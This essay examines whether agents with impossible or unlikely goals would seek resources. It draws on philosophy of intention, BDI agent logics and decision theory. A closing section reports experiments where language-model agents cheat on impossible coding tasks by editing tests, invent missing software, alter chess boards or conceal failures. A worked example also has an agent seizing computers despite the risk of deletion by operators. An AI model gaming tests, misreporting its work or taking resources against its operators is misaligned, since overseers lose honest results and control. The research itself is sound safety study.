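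In a better-known passage from Book II of the *Treatise*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Hume says that reason can condemn a passion only if the passion rests on a false supposition or chooses means that aren't sufficient for its end. The agent's desire for the last digit doesn't rest on a false supposition, because the agent knows there is no such digit. Suppose it collects computers for the sake of the last digit anyway, knowing that they won't help. These means are insufficient, but Hume blames only the false belief behind such a choice. This agent has no false belief, so Hume has nothing to criticize.

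This is the same difficulty Hume had with the guest who sits singing in a burning hotel. The guest neglects means he knows would save him, while the agent takes means it knows are useless. Both have true beliefs, yet something still seems wrong. Expected utility theory, like Hume's view, permits the agent to collect the computers, but the theory does so only because the agent has nothing better to do. If the agent disliked using electricity, the theory would require it to stop.

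Kant says that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as reason decides what he does, the indispensable means that "lie in his power". This condition doesn't quite excuse someone whose end is impossible, because some of the indispensable means may still lie in her power. A person needs a pen to write down the last digit of pi, for example, and most people can easily get one. If someone could will to write down the last digit, Kant's principle would require her to will getting a pen.

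A better answer is that she can't will this end, or at least can't do so rationally. Kant's "willing" is closer to intending than to wanting. In the encyclopedia's example, a person can coherently want to own a BMW without intending to take the kind of job that would pay for one. Someone who knows that pi has no last digit can at most wish that she could write it down, and Kant's principle doesn't require her to take the means, such as getting a pen, to something she only wishes for.

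### Can an agent intend what it believes it won't do?

Philosophers disagree about how much you have to believe in order to intend to do something. The encyclopedia lists three answers. The strong one is that you must believe you will do it, the medium one is that you must believe you possibly will, and the weak one is that you must not believe you won't.

The strong answer seems too demanding. A cyclist may intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home while knowing that he tends to ride on autopilot. He might not believe that he will stop, but he doesn't believe that he won't. The agent that wants the last digit, however, is certain that it won't succeed. On the weak answer, it can't intend to write down the last digit, and on the other two it could intend this only by having contradictory beliefs.

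People can still intend things that are in fact impossible. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can use a straightedge and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Before then, a mathematician could coherently intend to do it. She would have had an ordinary reason to buy a better compass, since she thought it might help.

Even the weak answer may be too strong as a claim about what is possible. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who is certain that he will break down under torture but is determined not to. Richard Holton argues from this example that people can intend an end without treating success as a live possibility, though he allows that doing so may be irrational. The safer principle is therefore that an agent can't *rationally* intend what it believes it won't do.

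The encyclopedia also discusses a premise called Effectiveness, which holds that if you ought to believe you won't achieve an end, you have no reason to intend it, because intending it would be pointless. The torture victim has a good reason to be determined, since his determination might help him hold out for an extra hour and give his friends time to escape. This suggests an objection to Effectiveness, but his reason comes from a different end, saving his friends, which he can achieve.

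Having no reason to intend something is different from having a reason to stop intending it. The argument in the encyclopedia therefore adds a second premise, Cost: for any end, there is some reason not to intend it. Jonathan Way's account of the costs of intending, given in a related discussion, suggests what this reason might be. Someone who intends an end keeps track of her progress and stays ready to take the means, which uses mental resources that are wasted if the end is unattainable.

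This argument is convincing for people, who have other uses for their attention, but less convincing for an agent that cares only about the last digit. On the desire-based theory of reasons, wasting attention matters only if the agent wants to use that attention for something, and this agent has no attainable use for it. It therefore has no reason either to keep the goal or to give it up. Someone with a value-based theory can say that the agent is wasting its abilities and has a reason to drop the last digit and find something worth doing. The two theories therefore differ about what this agent ought to do, although we would still need to know how the machine works to predict whether it would do it.

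### Wishes

It doesn't seem irrational to keep wanting something after concluding that it is unattainable. A widow who wants her husband back isn't making a mistake, even if she is certain that he is dead. But she would be making a mistake if she intended to bring him back and began saving money to do it.

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) build this difference into a logic that describes software agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent's desires can conflict, but its goals are chosen desires that must be consistent with one another and that the agent must believe are achievable. By this standard, the agent that wants the last digit has a desire but no goal. Defenders of instrumental convergence usually don't use "goal" so narrowly. Expected utility theory doesn't have this restriction either, since it can assign a high utility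 to an outcome that the agent is certain will never happen.

A hopeless desire requires very little of the agent that has it. Means-end coherence applies to intentions, so it doesn't apply to a mere wish. Michael Smith's account applies to desires, but it doesn't require the agent to want any means. If the agent desires the last digit with a strength of 100, its desire for a second computer should have a strength of 100 × 0 = 0, because it assigns zero probability to the computer helping.

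The football fan can't affect the match, but she thinks her team has a chance, and that its chance would be better if the striker's ankle healed. On Smith's account, she should therefore want the ankle to heal, even though she can do nothing about it. The desire for the last digit gives rise to no further desires of this kind, because nothing anyone did could make success more likely.

### A puzzle about "only if"

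We can derive a puzzle from the standard definition of means-end incoherence using only elementary logic. The definition includes the belief that the agent will achieve its end only if it intends a certain means. In one of the encyclopedia's arguments, this belief is a plain conditional, "If I will E, then I intend to M", where E is the end and M is the means. Logicians often read such a sentence as a material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

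Suppose an agent believes that it will never achieve the end. Given that belief, the first part of the conditional is false, so the whole conditional is true whatever M is. The torture victim intends not to break down but believes that he will. It follows from his belief that he will hold out only if he intends to hum a tune. If he draws this conclusion and doesn't intend to hum, the definition counts him as incoherent, even though he makes no mistake by not humming.

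On the narrow reading of the requirement, the result is even stranger. Given his end and his belief, rationality requires him to intend to hum and also to intend not to hum. An agent that somehow intended to write down the last digit of pi would have to intend to get a second computer and also to intend to destroy the one it had. Any agent with an unattainable end would have to pursue every subgoal and its opposite, which would be an absurd form of instrumental convergence.

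The wide reading gives a more sensible result, because it also lets the agent comply by dropping the end or the belief about means. The agent can't comply by intending all the means, because it can't coherently intend both to hum and not to hum. It shouldn't drop its belief about means, because that belief follows from its belief that it will fail, for which it has excellent evidence. The only option left is to drop the end, which agrees with the principle that an agent can't rationally intend what it believes it won't do.

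Even so, the wide reading implies too many faults. On that reading, the torture victim violates one requirement by not intending to hum, another by not intending to whistle, and so on. If he is irrational, he makes only one mistake, which is intending to hold out while believing that he won't. People might avoid most of the extra violations because they don't bother to believe every conditional that follows from their other beliefs. But a machine that was very good at logic might well notice these conditionals, and noticing them shouldn't make it guilty of many new faults.

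Changing how we read the conditional would be better, but some obvious changes don't help. Elsewhere the encyclopedia considers a version on which the agent believes that E is impossible for it unless it intends M. If the agent thinks that E is impossible anyway, this condition also holds for every M. Saying that the agent *would* fail if it *didn't* intend M doesn't help either, because the agent believes that it would fail in any case.

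It helps to require that the means make a difference. Means-end coherence then applies only when the agent believes that it has some chance of achieving the end if it intends the means, and no chance if it doesn't. The swimmer who must register online believes this about registering, but the torture victim doesn't believe it about any action, so means-end coherence doesn't require him to hum, whistle or do anything else. This reading also fits the ordinary idea that a means is something that may help bring about an end.

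Both solutions allow the agent that wants the last digit to ignore second computers, but they differ on what counts against intending that end. If we keep the material conditional and use the wide reading, means-end coherence itself requires the agent not to intend it. If we require the means to make a difference, means-end coherence does not apply, and only the belief condition on intention counts against having the end.

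### Rules for giving up

Researchers who design software agents have written rules for handling impossible goals. The best-known rule comes from *Intention is choice with commitment*, a 1990 paper in which Cohen and Levesque set out when an agent can drop its goals and offer their principles as specifications for artificial agents. They followed Bratman in many respects. *Cohen and Levesque*, an online summary of their theory, lists seven properties that an account of intention should have, including that agents believe their intentions are possible and don't believe they will fail to carry them out.

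Their central idea is the persistent goal. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, an agent has a persistent goal if three things are true:

- It chooses that something be true later.
- It believes that this isn't true now.
- It won't stop choosing it until it believes either that it is true or that it never will be.

The last condition specifies only when the agent *may* give up. It must give up because of the theory's realism constraint, which lets the agent choose only futures that it believes possible. If the agent believes that it will never write down the last digit, then it doesn't do so in any future it believes possible, and so not in any future it can choose. It can therefore no longer have the last digit as a goal.

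An expected-utility maximizer that learns of the proof keeps its utility function and becomes indifferent between its options, while Cohen and Levesque's agent drops the goal. If that agent has no other goals, their rule doesn't specify what it should do next.

Under this rule, an agent may have to keep pursuing a subgoal after dropping the goal it was meant to serve. Suppose an agent has made getting a second computer a persistent goal in its own right, because it thought the computer would help it find the last digit. It then learns that there is no last digit and drops that goal. But it still doesn't have the computer and still thinks it could get one, so by the definition it can't give up trying. Designers can avoid this with what Rao and Georgeff call a relativized commitment, which an agent may also drop when certain other conditions hold. Here, the condition would be that the agent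 no longer wants the last digit. Whether a machine stops gathering resources when its goal becomes hopeless can therefore depend on whether its designers included this condition.

Rao and Georgeff distinguish three ways of being committed to an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops its intention if it stops believing that success is still an option. An open-minded agent keeps its intention only as long as what it intends is still one of its goals, so it can give up for other reasons too. An agent can also combine these, for example by being open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. It is then free to change its ends but won't reconsider a means once it has committed to it.

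A blindly committed agent would keep looking for the last digit of pi whatever it learned about pi. Rao and Georgeff also require an agent to believe that anything it intends is achievable, so this agent has to go on believing that it can find the last digit for as long as it intends to. They also assume that agents eventually give up every intention, and from this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. Here that belief would be false, because pi has no last digit. The agent avoids intending something it believes impossible only by holding false beliefs, which is a good reason not to build a blindly committed agent.

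The single-minded agent does better, since it can drop its intention when it learns of the proof. Until then, it has good reason to seek the usual subgoals, because it still thinks they might help. The rule therefore protects people only from an agent that has recognized that its goal is impossible.

Cohen and Levesque's theory makes this recognition look easier than it is. It assumes that no agent keeps a persistent goal forever. An agent can drop such a goal only by coming to believe that it has succeeded or that it never will. If the agent is never wrong about having succeeded, it can drop an impossible goal only by coming to believe that it never will succeed. The theory thus implies that any such agent will one day discover that its goal is impossible, even if it never studies the question. Creel and colleagues describe a related result for which Munindar Singh criticized the theory.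 Under similar assumptions, an agent that never comes to believe its goal impossible is bound to see the goal come true, even if it does nothing to achieve it. Creel and colleagues respond by adding an assumption that agents don't put off acting forever. *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* objects more broadly that the only way to justify Cohen and Levesque's definition of commitment leaves it empty.

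An agent might also be wrong to think that its goal is impossible. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes agents that drop a goal they believe to be impossible but may take it up again if they later decide they were mistaken. This makes sense for a delivery machine that finds a road closed and then learns of another route. An agent can't do this if it starts with a credence of exactly 0 that its goal is attainable and follows Bayes's rule, because no evidence could change its mind. An agent that can change its mind may return to its old goal and would then have a use for computers and electricity again.

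## What if the goal is only very unlikely, or can be attained in part?

An agent that cares about only one goal has a reason to seek resources if they would raise its chance of success even slightly. The agent that wants to find the last digit of pi is indifferent to them only because nothing it does can change its chance of success.

Suppose an agent wants only to read an encrypted message, and can do so only by guessing the key. Someone will erase the message tonight. Before then, the agent's own computer can try one in a billion of the possible keys, while 1,000 computers could try one in a million. If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, taking over the extra computers raises the agent's expected utility from 0.000000001 to 0.000001. So the agent should take them over, just as it should if they raised its chance of success from 10 percent to 90 percent.

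Suppose the extra computers run a weather station, and keeping the station open is worth one hundredth as much to the agent as reading the message. If the agent took the computers, it would gain 0.000000999 and lose 0.01, so it should leave them alone. If the computers raised its chance of reading the message from 10 percent to 90 percent, it would gain 0.8 and still lose only 0.01, so it should take them.

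In general, if the agent has to choose between pursuing a subgoal and carrying on as it is, it should pursue the subgoal when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C*.

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the agent's chances of achieving its goal with and without the subgoal, *V* is the value of achieving the goal, and *C* is the expected loss of other things it values. If *C* is 0, any increase in its chances is enough to justify pursuing the subgoal. The agent that wants to read the message should take the computers only if *C* is less than about a millionth of *V*.

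As in Tarsney's takeover example, poor prospects also make an agent bolder. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the operators will catch the agent and delete it before it tries any keys. If it cares only about the message, it should still try to take the computers, because its chance of success would be 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in 100 million, which is ten times its chance without them.

### Knowing that a goal is unattainable

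People can know things without being completely certain of them. A woman may know that her car is outside her house, but she wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. If knowledge allows this much doubt, an agent can know that its goal is unattainable and still have a credence of one in a billion that it will succeed.

Arguably, a reasonable agent should keep some credence in anything logically possible. No evidence can raise a credence of 0, so an agent with that credence has in effect decided to ignore any evidence it might find, which seems unreasonable if the claim could be true. The delivery machine that still has its package at 12:01 might have a fast clock, and the chess program in a hopeless position might have an opponent who resigns by mistake. If these machines allow for such possibilities, their chances of attaining their goals are very small but not zero.

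The principle has exceptions. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a prize of *x* years of happy life, where *x* is a random number between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such numbers, so if each had the same positive probability, the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Each exact number has a probability of 0, even though one of them will come up. An agent can therefore have a credence of 0 in something it knows is possible.

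The principle also doesn't apply to the goal of finding the last digit of pi, because success is logically impossible and an ideal reasoner would give it a credence of 0. But a real machine might misread a proof or have a faulty memory, so it could reasonably have a little doubt even about mathematics.

A little doubt that the goal is impossible isn't always enough to give the agent a reason to seek computers. If pi had a last digit, much of what the agent believes about numbers would be wrong, and it might have no idea whether more computers would help. If it thinks its chance of success is one in a trillion with or without them, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and it is still indifferent. The agent that wants to read the message, however, knows exactly how more computers would help.

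### What is it worth to check?

An agent that is unsure whether its goal is attainable may want to find out. Bostrom explains that, in formal models, the value of information is the expected value of the agent's best decisions with the information minus the expected value of its best decisions without it. This value is never negative in the models, which assume that others can't see what the agent knows.

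Suppose the agent now has the key, but its records indicate that someone has already erased the message. It has a credence of one in a million that the records are wrong. A search will find the message if they are, but searching means giving up something worth one hundredth as much as the goal. Without further information, the agent shouldn't search, because 0.000001 is less than 0.01.

A perfectly reliable check would let the agent search only if the message still existed, and the agent would then gain 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The check is therefore worth 0.000001 × 0.99 = 0.00000099, or just under a millionth of the value of the goal. The agent should make the check if it would lose less than that by doing so.

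An agent with no other goals might have no use for this check. It would lose nothing it values by searching, so it would search whatever the check showed. It would still value information that helped it search in the right place. Suppose the message, if it exists, is equally likely to be on either of two disks, and the agent has time to search only one. Learning which disk to search would raise its chance of success from one in two million to one in a million.

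Doubt can therefore bring back a motive to seek knowledge, and the computers and time needed to use it. Suppose the agent can search repeatedly, and each search has a one-in-ten chance of missing the message if it exists. After one unsuccessful search, its credence that the message exists falls to about one in ten million, and after another to about one in a hundred million. An agent with no other goals would keep searching, because each search might succeed and it loses nothing by trying. It is never quite sure that it has failed, much as Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips keeps counting because it is never quite sure that it has succeeded.

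Even a small downside to searching would stop it. If the downside of each search were a billionth of the value of the goal, it would give up after three unsuccessful searches, because a fourth would have only about a 0.9 in a billion chance of success.

### Goals that come in degrees and goals that never end

Some goals are impossible to finish but easy to make progress toward. Nobody can finish calculating pi, but an agent that wants to calculate its digits indefinitely succeeds a little more with each one. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can also attain its goal in part, although it could in principle finish. Bostrom points out that the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put distant matter out of reach. The number of paperclips the agent could make therefore has a maximum, though the agent might never know that it had reached it.

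People usually think goals that can only be attained in part strengthen the case for convergence. An agent that wants only to reach the ten-trillionth digit may already have so many computers that more would only slightly raise its chance of success. An agent that wants digits without end can always use another computer, and it never reaches a point where it has finished and would lose nothing by being shut down. Another computer will almost certainly produce more digits, so this agent doesn't have to act on a small chance of success. Bostrom expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement especially highly if its goals are "fairly unbounded" and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the future to suit its goals.

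Impatience may not stop such an agent from expanding. Suppose the agent gains 5 units of value and loses 2 by launching a space probe, and it cares a million times less about what happens 100 million years from now. For a probe launched then, the gain is now worth 0.000005 to the agent and the loss 0.000002, so the agent still favors the launch. Bostrom uses this reasoning to argue that an agent that discounts the future might always find it worthwhile to keep expanding.

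But a goal without end doesn't always justify unlimited resources. Suppose the first trillion digits are worth 1 to the pi agent, the next trillion 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. It always prefers more digits, but if each trillion requires giving up something else it values at 0.01, it will stop after seven trillion, because the eighth is worth only 1/128, or about 0.008. If every trillion were worth 1, it would never stop.

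A limited goal can also justify a great deal of expansion. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to defend the planet and to work out better ways of running it.

### Getting closer to an impossible goal

On a fit-based account, an agent can promote a goal by making the world match it more closely, even if a perfect match is impossible. Sharadin and Dellsén give the example of an ascetic who desires that none of his desires be satisfied. He can't satisfy this desire, because he would then have a satisfied desire. But a pill that frustrated many of his other desires would bring him closer, and they think he has a reason to take it.

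Eden Lin agrees that the ascetic has a reason to take the pill, but thinks it comes from a different desire, to have as few satisfied desires as possible. If the ascetic had only the impossible desire, Lin says, even a mildly unpleasant pill wouldn't be worth taking. Sharadin and Dellsén reply that if one pill frustrated one more desire than another pill did, he would have more reason to take it. They also suggest that impossible desires might provide reasons that reasons from attainable desires always outweigh.

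An agent that wants to write down *every* digit of pi is like the ascetic. It can't succeed, but it seems to get closer with each digit, so on a fit-based account it has a reason to get more computers. An agent that wants to write down only the last digit doesn't get any closer, because there is no last digit. A purely probabilistic account treats these agents alike, since neither has any chance of success. If Sharadin and Dellsén are right that reasons from impossible desires may always be outweighed by reasons from attainable ones, the agent that wants every digit might seek computers only when no attainable desire counted against doing so.

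It is hard to say how much closer this agent gets. Sharadin and Dellsén suggest thinking of fit as the proportion of a desire that is satisfied, but a trillion digits and two trillion digits are both 0 percent of an infinite list. We could instead use *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of digits in trillions. The fit is then 0.9 for 9 trillion digits and 0.99 for 99 trillion, and it never reaches 1.

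This measure would make the agent cautious. It would prefer a guaranteed 9 trillion digits, with a fit of 0.9, to a coin toss between 99 trillion and none, with an expected fit of 0.495. An agent that valued every digit equally would prefer the coin toss, which yields 49.5 trillion digits on average. The agents behave differently because only the first has an upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

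### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Such a limit matters especially when an agent has a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are about to die and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade seems worth making, since it multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the probability of getting them. But after 50,000 trades, your ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you will almost certainly die that night.

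They show that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features. On a *reckless* theory, for any guaranteed good and any tiny probability, a large enough gain with that probability would be better. On a *timid* theory, there are cases where no increase in a gain, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability. On the third kind of theory, the last ticket isn't better than the first even though each ticket is better than the one before it.

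An agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless if there is no limit to how much utility a finite gain can have, and timid if there is a limit. A reckless pi agent that values every digit equally would give up a trillion guaranteed digits for a one-in-a-billion chance of slightly more than 10²¹ digits. A timid agent might refuse any such gamble.

Under some weak assumptions that Beckstead and Thomas set out, reckless agents also prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any guaranteed finite gain. For the pi agent, an infinite gain would mean calculating forever. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) mentions the physicist Freeman Dyson's argument that a computer could run forever on a finite amount of energy if it hibernated from time to time and the universe had the right structure. The universe probably doesn't have that structure, but a reckless pi agent might still use its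 resources to pursue this idea instead of calculating, because it would give up any finite number of guaranteed digits for a chance of calculating forever.

Wilkinson accepts a slightly stronger form of recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, as a claim about what is morally better. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. According to expected value theory, the research is better, but Wilkinson thinks there are good arguments for fanaticism even if that theory is false.

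He doesn't trust the intuition that the donor should ignore the tiny chance, because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar problem for timid theories. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, the value of helping people today could depend on how well things once went in distant galaxies. Russell (2021) examines both arguments in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Philosophers still disagree about fanaticism.

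These arguments don't show that a machine will be reckless. On an instrumentalist view, a pi agent makes no mistake if it cares less and less about each further digit, even if this makes it timid. Expected utility theory allows both reckless and timid agents, so we need to know how a particular machine values its possible gains.

Timid agents can also act on very small probabilities. Suppose there is a limit to how much a paperclip maker can value paperclips, and according to its records it has nearly reached that limit. If the records are correct, another thousand paperclips are worth almost nothing to it, but if the records are wrong and it has hardly any paperclips, another thousand would be worth a lot. It might therefore use its resources mainly to prepare for the unlikely case that its records are wrong.

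### Ignoring small chances

An agent can also avoid recklessness by ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. If the agent that wants to read the message ignores chances below one in 100,000, it treats both one in a billion and one in a million as zero. It is then indifferent to the extra computers, like the agent that wants the last digit of pi.

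Smith argues that real agents can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error. Since agents may ignore outcomes with a probability of 0, they must also be allowed to ignore outcomes with a probability very close to 0. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. Agents could then ignore outcomes with probabilities up to twice the original threshold, then three times, and eventually all outcomes. He adds that the difference between 0 and any positive probability "seems categorical, unlike most probability differences."

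Wilkinson's reply is a convincing objection to Smith's argument, but a machine might still ignore small chances. If it rounded probabilities to five decimal places, it would record both one in a billion and one in a million as 0.

Wilkinson also points out that Smith prefers a version with a movable threshold. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, the threshold is lower than the probability of the least likely one. Under this version, the agent wouldn't ignore its one-in-a-billion chance of reading the message, so it would still want the computers.

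A fixed threshold has another problem, because we can divide a likely outcome into many unlikely ones. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. An agent that ignored every one of these possibilities would ignore the whole ten years. Similarly, an agent that considered one key at a time might never try any, even if it had time to try 90 percent of them.

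They therefore describe an improved rule, which they call tail discounting. Roughly, an agent following this rule uses the unlikely best and worst outcomes only to break ties. If the agent that wants to read the message has no other goals, the remaining outcomes are equally good whether or not it takes the computers. The tiny increase in its chance of success breaks the tie, so it takes them.

The table compares these rules when the extra computers would raise the agent's chance from one in a billion to one in a million. In the last column, the agent would also certainly lose something else it values by taking the computers.

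| How the agent treats small chances | No other goals | Something else to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected utility, with no limit on utility | Takes the computers | Takes them if the goal is worth more than about a million times the loss |
| Maximizes expected utility, and no goal can be worth more than 1,000 times the loss | Takes the computers | Leaves them |
| Ignores chances below one in 100,000 | Indifferent | Leaves them |
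| Uses such chances only to break ties | Takes the computers | Leaves them |

Among agents with no other goals, only the agent that ignores small chances loses all motive to seek computers. But engineers would have good reason not to build a machine that applied this rule to everything, because it would also ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. If it took that risk a million times, and the risks were independent, it would have about a 63 percent chance of killing at least one person.

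## What do AI systems do when a task cannot be done?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and edit files. When it has no legitimate way to complete a task, it sometimes cheats and sometimes stops and reports the problem, depending heavily on its instructions and on whether it has an easy way to stop. Most experiments on this behavior use coding tasks, because researchers can make a coding task impossible and then check automatically whether the agent cheated.

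### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts two standard collections of coding tasks. In each task, an agent has to write or repair a program to fit a written description, and automatic tests check the result. The researchers altered the tests so that a program that fit the description would fail. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it.

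The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions were not to change them, and to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed one. An agent could pass only by editing the tests or by writing code that did not match the description, so Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating.

The study tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On 349 tasks that involved repairing large existing programs, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54 percent of the time when the tests contradicted each other. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 percent of the tasks with contradictory tests. On 103 self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 percent of the time.

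These figures don't measure how often the agents would have given up. In the main experiment, an agent that failed the tests received feedback and had to keep working until it ran out of turns, even if it had spotted the problem immediately. When the researchers let agents end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate of cheating on the contradictory repair tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

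The wording of the instructions also affected how often the models cheated. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest ones, while o3's rate fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The loosest instructions told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. An agent could not do both, so passing the tests under those instructions is weak evidence that it had abandoned what the user wanted.

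### Newer models and missing software

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent of impossible coding problems and the newer Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5 percent. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 20 percent for Mythos Preview. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a similar instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6 percent) than without it (24 percent).

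Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, made tasks impossible by having agents set up programs that needed software the agents couldn't get, for instance because it was on a private company server. The agents could pass the tests only by inventing a replacement for the missing software or by changing the tests.

In SetupX, an existing setup system, agents running Qwen3.5 Plus made such replacements in all 16 runs when no rule forbade them. When a rule forbade replacements and told the agents to report the problem instead, they still made them in 15 of 24 runs. Matter then built a simpler system that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report. None of its 16 runs, which used Qwen3.5 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, ended in cheating. In another existing system, this remedy worked only after Matter also replaced a prompt that overemphasized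 passing tests.

Matter removed components from three other programs whose originals were publicly available. SetupX recovered the correct components every time and didn't invent replacements.

### Did the agent give up its goal?

An agent that games the tests may have recognized that the stated goal was hopeless and adopted an attainable one, such as passing the tests. Alternatively, it may have wanted only to pass the tests from the start, perhaps because its training rewarded this. Or it may not believe that the task is impossible, in which case its behavior is no evidence of what agents do when they believe a goal is hopeless.

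Some agents may have cheated because they didn't recognize the problem. GPT-5 cheated more when one expected answer was wrong than when two tests contradicted each other. If only one answer is wrong, an agent can easily suppose that it has misread the description or that the test reflects what the user really wants. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had to replace some outdated settings, but a faulty test required the program to prefer an outdated one. The agent said that preferring the outdated setting would keep older programs working. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation when an agent passes contradictory tests, because it is unlikely to satisfy both without noticing that they conflict.

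*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports that agents frequently continued tasks that required a capability they lacked. In Matter's first experiments, agents often didn't open the file that explained where the missing software normally came from. They knew the installation had failed but may not have known that nothing they did could make it work.

The most direct evidence would be a statement by the agent, before it cheats, that the task is impossible. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior. Researchers can also tell the agent that the task is impossible and see what it does next. Zhang (2026) did this in *The Troy Moment* with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven contradictory tasks from ImpossibleBench. The first message said that no change to the program could satisfy the tests and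 that changing the tests was not allowed.

No agent edited the tests in the 150 valid runs where nobody claimed that this was allowed. In another 52 runs, a message falsely claimed that a person had authorized the edit, and agents edited the tests in 3 of them. Under Zhang's own instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 referred the problem to a human in all 53 of its runs. When the instructions told it to stop if it found a flawed test, it referred the problem to a human in only 6 of 28 runs and usually just stopped in the rest.

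Zhang also distinguished between recognizing the contradiction, seriously considering the forbidden edit, and making the edit. An agent that considers the edit and rejects it gives better evidence of restraint than one that never thinks of it. In one set of seven runs with the false authorization, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously considered the edit in five and made it in two.

We can't conclude from this that newer models cheat less than GPT-5 did, because Zhang counted only edits to the tests. Zhong and colleagues also counted passes by agents that wrote code to get around the tests without editing them. Still, agents told explicitly that their task was impossible usually didn't look for a forbidden way to finish it.

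Chess agents seem to have reacted differently. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents played a much stronger chess program and occasionally changed the board position in their own favor, especially when the researchers told them that they couldn't win by normal play. Zhang's agents also knew that the ordinary method wouldn't work, but they had an explicit prohibition and a way to report the problem.

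Even if an agent believes its task is impossible, it is hard to tell whether it has changed its goal. An agent that tries the honest method first might have wanted only to pass the tests all along, because honest solutions usually pass. In a better experiment, researchers would wait until the agent says the task is impossible, then let it choose between reporting this and taking an easy shortcut that passes the tests. An agent that cares only about passing will take the shortcut, while one that cares only about doing what the task describes has no use for it.

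But an agent that takes the shortcut might have wanted all along to satisfy the description and to pass the tests, and cared more about the description. Once it knew that it couldn't do both, passing the tests might be the only thing left to gain. It would then behave just like an agent that had dropped its original goal under a rule like Cohen and Levesque's and taken up a new one. Researchers could try to tell these cases apart by offering the agent similar trade-offs before it learns that the task is impossible, to see whether it already cared about passing the tests.

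Giving a model the option to flag a task for a human is similar to this experiment. GPT-5 cheated far less when it had that option, although flagging a task didn't help it pass. This suggests it had no overriding desire to pass the tests. However, the option may also have been a hint that some tasks were faulty, making GPT-5 more likely to notice the faults.

An agent's final report can provide further evidence. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), researchers disabled the tools that agents needed to read a file, or asked for a document that didn't exist, to test whether the agents would honestly report failure. An agent that knowingly conceals a failure must believe that it failed. But researchers first have to distinguish a lie from a mistake, which can be difficult. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* explains that Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition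 of deception for its impossible coding task after publishing its first results.

### Looking for the usual subgoals

Other experiments test directly for behavior such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Their results can be evidence about the prediction of what machines will do, but not about the claim of what a rational agent ought to do.

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behavior. They use another language model to judge whether each response expresses reasoning toward instrumental goals.

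Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the test to OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released versions from many stages of training. Such reasoning appeared in 25 percent of responses after the model had learned from example answers. The share rose to 46 percent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 12 percent by the end. So reinforcement learning didn't steadily increase this kind of reasoning, at least in this model.

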